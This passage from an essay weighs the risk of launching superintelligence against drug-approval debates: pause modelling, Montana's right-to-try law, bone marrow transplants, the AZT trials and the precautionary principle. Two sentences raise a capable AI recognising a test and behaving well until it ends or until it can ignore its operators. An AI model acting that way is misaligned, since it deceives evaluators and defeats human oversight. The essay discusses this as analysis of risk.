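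The example also includes a more careful forecast of what rivals would do. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and algorithms, so they would slow down too. Even if rivals would build it anyway, they might not build it as soon. The group thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

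### What a year's lead can buy

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tested whether a regulator could limit the danger without losing the lead. His model uses the AI Futures Project's example and adds two promises. The first is a monthly ceiling on risk, a hazard rate of 4.9% for three companies combined. The second is that no advance will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline represents the threat that a rival could overtake during a longer delay.

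Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times to bring it below the ceiling. If companies used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any plan. A lead of six months would raise that minimum to 72%, and a lead of two years would lower it to 41%.

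Gan found a plan that comes fairly close to the minimum. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI along the original path, one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the original research takes an eighth of the available computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

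Persuading companies to accept this would be hard, since their customers would receive nothing for two and a half years. The plan also assumes that lessons from today's models will still protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as AI improves, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumed, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The numbers therefore follow from the AI Futures Project's guesses, and they leave out how a real rival would react.

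### How real pauses can go wrong

An ideal pause stops everyone, lasts exactly as long as it is useful and has no side effects. Real pauses may fail on all three points. Bostrom fears that a temporary ban could become permanent, while Carlsmith worries more about pauses that some developers evade or that break down.

Someone may continue development in secret. Chips are hard to hide because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers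 would have less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

Agreements may also become less stable as they age. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose chip stocks keep growing. As the stocks grow, either country could secretly reach the frontier at which development was paused more quickly, leaving the other less time to respond. In the paper's calibration, matched safety research that both sides can verify extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

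Unused chips would also allow very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which breaking the agreement would put each side's chips at risk. In the running example, a pause that collapsed after three years would still have cut the launch risk from 20% to 14.6%. The rush that followed would have to make the launch more than a third riskier to cancel that reduction. That could happen, but a pause can be worthwhile even if it ends earlier than planned.

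Ending a pause safely may be as difficult as enforcing it. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve its next model without passing those secrets to competitors. An international body would probably employ people from rival countries, so the United States would expect any methods it disclosed to reach China at once. The leading country could share its secrets and give up its lead, or refuse and leave the inspectors unable to judge whether its AI is safe.

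This difficulty leads to Carlsmith's main worry, that a pause could concentrate power. An aviation regulator can ground aircraft without owning any. But if no such neutral regulator exists for AI, countries may merge their AI projects into one, or a single country may use military superiority to stop the others. Whoever controlled the only permitted project could have more power than any government in history. Carlsmith also fears that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian countries during a pause.

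These are serious objections even to a pause that prevents extinction. In Carlsmith's two-country example, mutual restraint gives a 90% chance of survival, compared with 50% for rushing. Restraint is the better choice only if the world it leads to is at least 56% as good as one run by your own country. A pause that ended in worldwide tyranny could fall below that threshold. But an unrestrained race can also leave one company or government in control of everyone else, so the comparison should include that risk. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates and several independent overseers as partial safeguards, and supports preparing to pause while admitting that the available options might be worse than none.

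### Whether "others will do it" is an excuse

A company that says its competitors would carry on without it is probably right, but companies tend to overstate what this justifies. It is a reason to build superintelligence only if the company would do so more safely than whoever replaced it. Every company can believe it is the safer one, but they can't all be right. If the risk in Carlsmith's example were 55% no matter who built superintelligence first, beating the rival would not reduce it.

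Joining the race also changes what other companies do. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the industry among more firms makes all of them hurry, and the AI Futures Project expects Chinese developers to slow down if American ones stop. A company that joins because the race is happening anyway speeds it up, and competitors can then cite that company as a reason to hurry.

Competition also doesn't excuse a company from precautions it could take without losing the lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power for safety from customers instead of from capabilities research. In this scenario, no advance is delayed, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. A company that declined to do this would be protecting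 its revenue, though lower revenue might eventually make it lose the lead too.

If rivals are the only obstacle, a company should welcome rules that bind all of them and help build ways to check compliance. As written, Anthropic's conditional promise to pause meets this standard, but its sincerity will be hard to judge until there is a way to verify that others have stopped. The excuse that someone else will build it is weaker for governments, which can bind every company in their territory, and weaker still for the United States and China together.

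A developer may be responsible for building a dangerous system even if someone else would have built it. A hired killer commits murder even when his client could easily have found another killer and would have done so. The victim is no worse off than in the no-action forecast, but most people would judge the killer against a different reference point, in which the victim is alive. Carlsmith mentions that a developer might leave the race for this kind of reason, because it finds destroying humanity unacceptable even if someone else is going to do it anyway. That position is respectable, but acting on it can do terrible harm. In the running example, a company that quits instead of using its lead raises the risk from 18% to 21.6%, which means about 290 million more expected deaths.

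## Untested drugs for dying patients

Every year thousands of Americans ask for a drug that no regulator has approved, because they expect their disease to kill them before one does. Their choice resembles that of Bostrom's heart patient. Lawmakers, judges and doctors have argued for decades about how much risk such people may take. Some of these disputes are about a forecast of what will happen to a patient without the drug, and others are about a reference point, such as the treatment a patient has a right to expect.

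### How patients get unapproved drugs

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, then decides whether the company may sell the drug. A patient who wants it sooner can try to join a trial, but trials have few places and often exclude the sickest people.

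The older way around this is expanded access, also called compassionate use. An FDA lawyer at a Reagan-Udall Foundation webinar (2026) defined it as the use of an investigational drug to treat someone with a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The purpose is treatment, not research. The company must first agree to supply the drug. The FDA then decides whether the potential benefit justifies the risk, as the law firm AGG explains in *Let It Grow*, and an ethics board must also approve.

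The evidence the FDA wants depends on how many people will take the drug and how ill they are. For a single patient, the doctor must judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. For widespread use against a serious disease, the FDA normally expects Phase 3 results or compelling Phase 2 results. It accepts weaker evidence if the disease is about to kill the patients. In every case, supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval.

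The Right to Try Act of 2018 removed the need for the FDA to permit a dying patient's use of an unapproved drug. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Trump Administration Shifts Policy to Accelerate Access to Psychedelic Drugs*, the Act covers patients with a life-threatening condition who have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial of the drug they want. The drug must have completed Phase 1. Only the patient, the doctor and the company have to agree to its use.

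Few patients seem to have used Right to Try. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The agency counts drugs, not patients, so the number of people treated is unknown. Doctors use expanded access far more often. In the 2023 financial year, the latest in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, they filed 2,288 new applications for single patients and the agency allowed 2,261. Over five years it allowed 17,806 of 17,964, although more than half of those date from 2020, the first year of the covid pandemic.

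The FDA's 99% approval rate suggests that the agency was never the main obstacle, but the figure leaves out everyone whose request never reached it. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) cites Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, who said companies are far more likely than the FDA to refuse. Neither route requires companies to supply a drug. They often cite short supply or safety, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, while supporters of right to try suspect that companies fear a death outside a trial could derail the drug's development. Large companies also have little reason to bypass the FDA, whose approval they will soon need.

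### The newer rules

The FDA issued final guidance on expanded access in November 2025 and revised it in April 2026. President Trump went further that April by signing an executive order, *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (White House, 2026), that directs the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to open the right-to-try route to psychedelics such as ibogaine. FDA Law Blog's *Sounds Great. Do You Want FDA Approval?* notes that the DEA still has to work out how doctors could legally prescribe substances that federal law treats as having no accepted medical use.

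States have meanwhile extended right to try to treatments that doctors design for one person, for instance from the patient's own genes. Such a treatment is first tested on the patient who takes it. New Hampshire passed such a law in August 2025, and Oklahoma became the eighteenth state to do so in May 2026, according to *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026), published by the Goldwater Institute, which drafted the model bill. Sen. Ron Johnson's *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026) describes a federal bill, introduced in June, as covering therapies that cannot undergo Phase 1 trials, for patients whose conditions are life-threatening or severely debilitating.

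Montana has gone furthest. Since July 2026, a company whose drug has passed early testing can pay $12,500 to apply to a review board and, if approved, sell the drug through licensed clinics at any price. The early testing sometimes involves as few as ten healthy people. Hamzelou (2026), in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, reports that in theory anyone who gives informed consent and can pay can get the drugs, including healthy people who want to live longer. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) relayed news of the first approval in September.

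The state imposes some safeguards. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each review board to have at least five members with no stake in the clinic, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands outcome data. Clinics must report serious adverse events within five days, and the boards must publish yearly totals. It is unclear whether the scheme will survive, since the FDA might enforce federal law against it. *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (2026), by Goodwin, another law firm, lists this as an open question.

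People who buy untested drugs in Montana may have a very different baseline from the patients Congress had in mind. A healthy forty-year-old who buys a longevity drug has about forty good years to lose. Taking a one-in-six chance of death would be as foolish for her as for the Russian roulette player, regardless of how the law classifies the sale.

### Whether a dying patient has nothing to lose

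Supporters of right to try often argue that a dying patient has nothing to lose. They reason that the disease will kill her soon and the drug can do nothing worse, so any chance of benefit makes it worth taking. This is a stronger claim than the similar one made for Bostrom's heart operation. The heart patient has a year of life to lose, and he accepts the operation because he might gain twenty.

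*Risks and Benefits of Phase 1 Oncology Trials* (Horstmann et al., 2005) reviewed 460 early trials of cancer treatments, with nearly 12,000 patients. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in about 11% of patients, and the treatment killed about 0.5%. The risk seems worth taking for someone with no other options, although a tumour can shrink without the patient living any longer.

An untested drug can also make a dying patient's remaining time worse. Suppose a patient has six months left, and a drug that never kills anyone offers a 10% chance of two more years. The expected gain is 2.4 months. If the side effects make her remaining six months half as good, she loses the equivalent of three months and would do better, on average, to refuse. If they make them only a quarter worse, she loses the equivalent of a month and a half and should accept. Patients differ in how much they mind nausea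 or a hospital bed, so it makes sense to let them choose. But that is an argument from autonomy, and it works only because patients have something to lose and can weigh it for themselves.

### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs, a University of Virginia student, had head and neck cancer that had stopped responding to treatment. Her oncologist thought cetuximab or gefitinib might help, but she did not qualify for the trials and the companies would not supply the drugs outside the trials. She died in 2001, aged 21. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA on behalf of terminally ill patients who wanted to buy drugs that had passed Phase 1 trials.

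In May 2006, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Alliance. Judge Judith Rogers wrote that the Constitution's ban on taking life or liberty without due process of law protects access to experimental drugs for mentally competent, terminally ill adults who have no approved options left. The FDA could still have kept its restrictions by persuading a lower court that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

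It never had to, because in August 2007 the full court reversed the ruling by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented on the panel, wrote for the majority. Courts treat a right that isn't listed in the Constitution as fundamental only if it has deep roots in the country's history. Griffith instead found a long history of governments regulating dangerous drugs. The Alliance had compared taking an experimental drug to killing an attacker in self-defence, but the majority answered that nobody yet knew whether these drugs would save anyone. The court left Congress and the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008.

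Rogers, now in dissent, objected that the courts protect many personal choices that the Constitution never mentions, while leaving the right to try to save one's life "out in the cold". She also pointed out that Congress did not require proof that drugs work until 1962. For most of American history, a dying person could try any drug a seller offered.

The judges disagreed more about which baseline to use than about what would happen to the patients. Rogers started from a sick person free to seek a cure, so the FDA had to justify interfering. Griffith's baseline was the long-established system of regulation, which meant the Alliance was asking for an exemption and had to show a right to it. Both baselines have some historical support, and no clinical trial could show which is correct.

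Later trials tested both drugs. *Platinum-Based Chemotherapy plus Cetuximab in Head and Neck Cancer* (Vermorken et al., 2008) found that adding cetuximab to chemotherapy raised median survival from 7.4 to 10.1 months in patients whose cancer had returned or spread. In a trial published the following year, gefitinib did no better than an old chemotherapy drug. But in 2001 the two had looked similarly promising, so even with a right to buy either, she would have had to guess between them. Cetuximab would probably have given her a few more months.

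### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the late 1980s, oncologists began treating breast cancer with chemotherapy at several times the usual dose. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, so doctors removed some of it beforehand and put it back afterwards. The treatment seemed bound to work because larger doses kill more cancer cells. Women in the first studies lived much longer than earlier patients had, but the studies had no control groups, and doctors had chosen women young and fit enough to survive the treatment, who would have outlived the average patient anyway.

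The treatment didn't need FDA approval, because the drugs were already on the market and surgeons don't need a licence for a new procedure. Insurers were the main barrier, and they began to relent after a Californian jury awarded $89 million in 1993 against one that had refused to pay for Nelene Fox's treatment. Fox had died of breast cancer. Several states then required insurers to cover the treatment. Rettig, Jacobson and colleagues (2007), in *False Hope*, estimate that more than 30,000 American women had it before trials showed it was ineffective.

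The trials took so long partly because women could have the transplant without joining one. A woman who enrolled had an even chance of being assigned standard treatment, and few who believed in the transplant would accept that. Antman and colleagues (1997) found in a registry study that only 11% of transplant patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs took part in the national randomised trials, and fewer than 1% of those whose cancer had spread. One trial for women with advanced disease, run from Philadelphia, took seven years to enrol 553 patients.

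Stadtmauer and colleagues (2000) reported the Philadelphia results for the 199 women who were randomised. After three years, 32% of the transplant group were alive, compared with 38% of those on ordinary chemotherapy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Peters and colleagues (2005) reported on 785 women whose cancer had reached at least ten lymph nodes but had not spread further. After five years, 71% of each group were alive. The high-dose treatment had killed 33 women, and the lower dose none. In both trials, some women died of cancer despite having the transplant.

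Later evidence was slightly more favorable to the treatment. When Berry and colleagues (2011) combined 15 trials with more than 6,000 high-risk patients, they found that the transplants delayed relapse, but any improvement in survival was too small to distinguish from chance. The treatment had also become safer with practice, and in Antman's registry, deaths within 100 days fell from 22% of patients in 1989 to 5% in 1995. Even at the lower rate, about 1,500 of 30,000 women would have died within 100 days, some of them from the cancer.

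These women had much more to lose than the nothing-to-lose argument implies. Although their cancer was dangerous, most of the women in Peters's trial were going to live at least five years on a milder treatment. Early access also harmed later patients, who had no part in the decision, because each transplant outside a trial slowed the discovery that they would be better off without one. Goodwin raises the same worry about Montana, where patients with enough money no longer have to accept a 50% chance of a placebo.

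One failed treatment doesn't show that patients should always wait. In the first placebo-controlled trial of AZT, a drug against HIV, 19 of 137 adults on the placebo died within months, compared with one of 145 on the drug. The trial's safety monitors stopped it ahead of schedule in 1986, and the FDA let more than 4,000 people take AZT before approving it in March 1987. Making those patients wait for a finished application would have been cruel. The breast cancer patients had similar reasons for hope, but the AIDS patients also had a small controlled trial that had shown, within months, that their drug worked.

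Drugs that patients take before approval are not mostly useless either. RAPS reports a study of 408 drugs that patients received through expanded access between 2010 and 2014, and 30% of them had been approved by September 2015. Some of the rest were still in trials, so the final share is probably higher. A patient picking one of these drugs would still have had a considerable chance of choosing one that never reached the market.

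### How many useless drugs to approve

A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. The usual standard for a trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Relaxing the standard lets through more useless drugs and more effective ones. Suppose a trial is large enough to detect 80% of effective drugs under the usual standard. The table shows what happens to 200 candidate drugs if the regulator keeps the same trial but lets a quarter of useless drugs pass.

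| Candidates | Chance that a useless drug passes | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 effective, 100 useless | 2.5% | 80 | 2.5 |
| 100 effective, 100 useless | 25% | 98 | 25 |
| 20 effective, 180 useless | 2.5% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 20 effective, 180 useless | 25% | 20 | 45 |

If half the candidates work, the looser standard adds 18 effective drugs and between 22 and 23 useless ones. That is worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the side effects are mild, but not if the disease is mild and the side effects are deadly.

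In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat worked out the best standard for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases. They used national statistics on death and disability to compare the harm side effects do to people who take a useless drug with the harm the disease does to people who go without an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best standard would let between 23.9% and 27.8% of useless drugs pass. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of the men who have it, the figure is between 1.2% and 1.5%. The single standard of 2.5% is therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and nearly twice as lenient as it should be for prostate cancer.

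These figures depend on how often new drugs work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat assume that each candidate has an even chance of being effective. If only one in ten is effective, as in the lower half of the table, relaxing the standard adds about four effective drugs and 40 useless ones, which would be hard to defend even for a deadly cancer. The calculation also largely leaves out the harm to later research from approving a useless drug. Judging by the transplant case, that harm can be large.

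Bostrom's tolerable risk of 97.1% comes from a similar comparison between the years of life a successful launch would add and the years a failed one would take away. The method is sound, and health economists regularly use versions of it, but they usually have trial data to put into it.

### The care patients get and the care they are owed

In 1994 an American and French trial showed that AZT could protect babies from HIV. Without treatment, 25.5% of infected mothers passed on the virus, compared with 8.3% of those who took AZT during pregnancy and labour and gave it to their newborns for six weeks. The regimen soon became standard in the United States. It cost about $800, far more than poor countries could spend on each pregnancy, so researchers began testing shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In most of these trials, some women received a placebo.

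Peter Lurie, then at the campaign group Public Citizen and later the FDA official who defended expanded access, attacked the trials with Sidney Wolfe in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission of the Human Immunodeficiency Virus in Developing Countries* (1997). They counted 15 trials outside the United States that gave some or all of the women no antiretroviral drug. No ethics board would have allowed this in the United States. Lurie and Wolfe wanted researchers to compare the short course with the full one, so that every woman received some treatment.

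Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two main US health research agencies behind the trials, replied the same year in *Ethical Complexities of Conducting Research in Developing Countries*. They argued that the women in the placebo groups would have had no treatment outside the trials either. Health ministries wanted to know whether a course they could afford was better than nothing, and they might not have learned this from a comparison with the full course, which they couldn't afford. A short course that did worse than the full one might still have saved thousands of babies, or it might have been useless.

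Whether the Bangkok trial harmed anyone depends on the baseline. In results that Shaffer and colleagues published in 1999, 18.9% of babies in the placebo group caught HIV, compared with 9.4% of those whose mothers took a short course of AZT from the 36th week of pregnancy. If the full regimen had cut infections by two-thirds, as it had in the earlier trial, the rate would have been about 6%. The short course prevented nine or ten infections per hundred babies compared with no treatment, and the placebo group was no worse off. But if all the mothers would otherwise have received the full regimen, the trial led to about three extra infections per hundred babies in the short-course group and 13 in the placebo group.

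Both sides could have agreed on all of these numbers. They disagreed about whether the baseline should be the care the women would actually have received or the care that researchers with American money owed them. Varmus and Satcher's baseline was right as a forecast, but a correct forecast doesn't settle what anyone is owed. A doctor who has a duty to help a patient isn't excused from it because nobody else would have helped.

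Lurie and Wolfe also argued that the lack of treatment in these countries resulted from the price the manufacturer had set, and was not simply a fact about the countries. Events soon supported their argument. Researchers stopped using placebos in February 1998 because of the Bangkok result, and in March the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, cut the price of AZT for pregnant women in developing countries by up to 75%. The placebo trials did answer an urgent question faster than the alternative might have, but some of the people who described the women's situation as given had the power to change it.

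### Testing the surgery analogy for AI

These cases support Bostrom's claims that refusing a dangerous treatment can be more dangerous than taking it, and that people should tolerate more risk as the alternative gets worse. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat reach the second conclusion for drugs, and the FDA already accepts it when it lets dying patients take drugs it would not approve for healthy people.

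The average person, however, has about 40 years left, and so is more like a healthy customer of a Montana clinic than a terminal patient like Abigail Burroughs. Bostrom can reply that what matters is the ratio of years gained to years risked, and that 1,400 to 40 is even better than the heart patient's 20 to 1. That is correct if the gain is real. The women who chose transplants were also forecast a large benefit, and that forecast at least came from studies of patients who had undergone the treatment.

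Most people would not qualify under the Right to Try Act either, because they have no life-threatening diagnosis. Nor has humanity as a whole exhausted the approved options. Tuberculosis, for example, still kills more than a million people a year, though a course of cheap antibiotics usually cures it. Those deaths belong in a forecast of the world without superintelligence, but many of them could be avoided in that world, just as Thailand's lack of AZT in 1997 could have been.

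The analogy is weakest where medicine relies on having many separate patients. Suppose a thousand patients need a drug that has an 80% chance of curing everyone who takes it and a 20% chance of killing them all. If they all take it at once, the expected number of deaths is 200. If one patient goes first and the others wait for the result, the expected number is 0.2. The first patient faces the same odds either way, so staggering the doses doesn't change the risk a selfish person should accept for herself. But it lets a doctor protect nearly everyone else, which no one can do with an AI launch that reaches all eight billion people at once.

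Doctors can waste this advantage. In March 2006 six healthy men in London took the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. By the time the first became seriously ill, the others had received it too. All six suffered organ failure but survived. British investigators later recommended that such trials leave enough time between the first volunteers to see how each one reacts.

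Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times larger than the one used in the same trial, which shows how badly earlier tests can mislead. A surgeon who quotes a one-in-six risk of death is reporting what happened to previous patients who had the same operation, whereas the 20% in the running example is an assumption about an event that has never occurred. Tests on weaker AI systems are the closest equivalent to a trial, and they have roughly the same limits as tests on monkeys: they provide some evidence but can mislead. This makes Bostrom's proposed pause just before full deployment more valuable, because developers could study the system itself. However, a sufficiently capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which no drug can do, so developers should be less confident in a good result.

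Regulators learn from failures only if somebody collects the evidence. The FDA has not used outcome data from any of the 21 right-to-try drugs in an approval decision. The Act largely prevents it from doing so, in order to reassure companies, so the next patient knows little more than those who have already taken the risk. Because so few of the women who had transplants were in trials, tens of thousands had them before doctors knew that the treatment didn't work. That discovery still came in time for everyone diagnosed later, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an AI launch that killed everyone.

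The analogy with untested drugs improves if superintelligence arrives gradually. Early failures might then be small enough to survive, and a rule like Montana's five-day deadline for reporting serious harm would be clearly useful. How much the analogy improves depends on whether the dangerous step can be divided into smaller ones. Giving an AI control of one hospital before a thousand is a kind of trial, but it would reveal little about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to ignore its operators.

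The closest medical parallel to a single worldwide AI launch may be the custom therapy that the newest state laws allow. Doctors make it for one patient, nobody has taken it before, and if it kills her, there is no second attempt. Legislators allow this because she is very ill, has no other options and has accepted the risk for herself. The staff of an AI developer cannot give that consent on behalf of eight billion people.

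## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

For a new drug, the burden of proof is on the company, which must show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. In most countries, a company can train a more powerful AI without anyone's approval, so the burden is on objectors to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market but the AI goes ahead. The precautionary principle is the usual argument for treating other technologies more like drugs. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) noted variations on it in at least 14 international documents.

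### The weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for doing nothing without telling governments what to do. Sunstein calls the weak form a truism but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly step against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem.

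*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) applies a similar rule to AI, under which the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. That is one expected death, and an AI launch that could kill eight billion people reaches the same figure at a risk of one in eight billion. The weak form of the principle therefore easily justifies paying attention to the risk of extinction from AI, but it is much less help in choosing between responses such as a research grant and a worldwide ban.

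Writers usually trace the strong form of the precautionary principle to the *Wingspread Statement*, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed on in 1998. They called for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when cause and effect were not fully established, and they put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Critics often take this to mean that an innovator must prove absolute safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls that a misconception, because the innovator only has to meet a set standard of proof, and how heavy the burden is depends on that standard.

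Each form of the principle presupposes a baseline. Principle 15 includes a forecast that damage may follow if governments do nothing, and it measures "degradation" against the current environment. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to start a new activity, which makes sense if the world without that activity is tolerably safe. The strong form uses that world as its reference point, and people who apply it often slip into treating the reference point as a forecast too.

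The Wingspread group asked decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action". "No action" is ambiguous here, as it is in American environmental reviews. For a company planning a reactor, it means not building it, but for a government planning to close one, it means leaving it open. The strong form of the principle is commonly described as "reversing" the burden of proof, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this depends on where the burden was before. Drug companies already bear it, so reversing it in medicine would mean making regulators prove that a drug is harmful.

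### What the burden of proof decides

In 2004 the philosopher and futurist Max More proposed the opposite allocation of the burden of proof, which he called the proactionary principle. He holds that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must justify the restriction. They must count the benefits people would forgo, treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones, and keep any measure in proportion to the danger. More's baseline is a world in which people keep inventing things, so he treats the restriction as the interference.

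The two rules can lead to different decisions even when everyone accepts the same evidence and the same limit on risk. For example, everyone might agree that a launch is acceptable only if its risk of extinction is below 5%.

| Range of risks that the evidence leaves open | If developers must prove safety | If opponents must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 40% | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 2% to 4% | Allowed | Allowed |
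| 10% to 40% | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The burden of proof matters only in the top row, where the limit falls inside the range. Current disagreement about AI falls in that row for almost any limit, which is why so much of the argument is about who must prove what. Better evidence would make the choice of rule less important.

The rule also affects how much evidence anyone collects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for dangers. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, considers it a main advantage of the strong form that firms must study the risks of their products before anyone is hurt. The point applies well to AI developers, who have the systems, staff and computing power that safety research needs.

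In reply, More argues that precaution stops people learning by experiment, and that doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. But a transfusion that went wrong killed only one patient, so his argument supports experimenting with AI only in ways that people would survive if the experiment failed.

### Why precaution can forbid every option

Sunstein takes the strong form of the precautionary principle to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. This goes further than the Wingspread text, though he thinks it matches what many enthusiasts mean. He objects that the strong form gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. Regulation creates risks as well, so a rule against creating risks would forbid it. For example, slow approval of medicines protects people from bad drugs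 but leads to the deaths of people who needed good ones, so it is unclear whether longer or shorter testing is more cautious.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in drinking water. A proposed American limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives. But spending on regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people die younger. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent, which would mean between 13 and 28 deaths a year from the arsenic rule. These estimates are disputed, and he doesn't endorse them. But the strong form of the precautionary principle applies even when the evidence of harm is disputed, so it forbids the new limit as well as the old one.

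Sunstein argues that many people find the strong form helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. People mind a loss from the status quo more than they value an equal gain, so they see the harm a new technology might do and overlook the harm it might prevent. They also remember vivid accidents and tend to think of nature as benign. Sunstein cites a figure of 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England from ionising radiation, only 25 of them caused by human activities.

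Sachs reads the strong form of the precautionary principle as a rule about who must produce evidence, and denies that it ignores trade-offs or demands the end of all risk. A law of that kind is coherent. The American drug approval system, for example, may be too strict for pancreatic cancer, but it doesn't forbid every option. Sunstein's objection works against a universal command to avoid risk, but much less well against a particular law with a stated standard of proof.

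Another reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the risks of a new technology should count for more than the risks of doing without it. Steel rejects this in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* because regulating is itself an action, so a government that bans a product causes the deaths that follow from the ban. This seems right about governments, but a company that decides not to build something can still draw the distinction.

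### Two attempts to repair the principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which precaution is clearly reasonable. He imagines two options. The first will either win you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either win you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you should take the second. This follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

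Maximin is absurd as a general rule, since it would have people refuse almost any gain to avoid a slightly worse bad outcome. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or only very insecurely.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
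4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions. Steel objects that the conditions make the choice too easy, because almost every decision rule recommends a precaution that is sure to prevent catastrophe and has almost no downside, whereas hard cases involve precautions with serious downsides.

Steel's own version has three adjustable parts: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. If the evidence of the harm meets the standard, one should take the precaution. Steel requires the parts to be in proportion, which involves two tests. Consistency requires that the same version of the principle not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass. The consistency test directly answers Sunstein, because it makes users check whether the precaution's own risks would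 rule it out under the same version. Steel points out that demanding stronger evidence of harm isn't enough, because there may be equally strong evidence that the precaution is harmful.

### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut all its reactors and Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity within months. Economists have since tried to estimate how many deaths the shutdowns caused.

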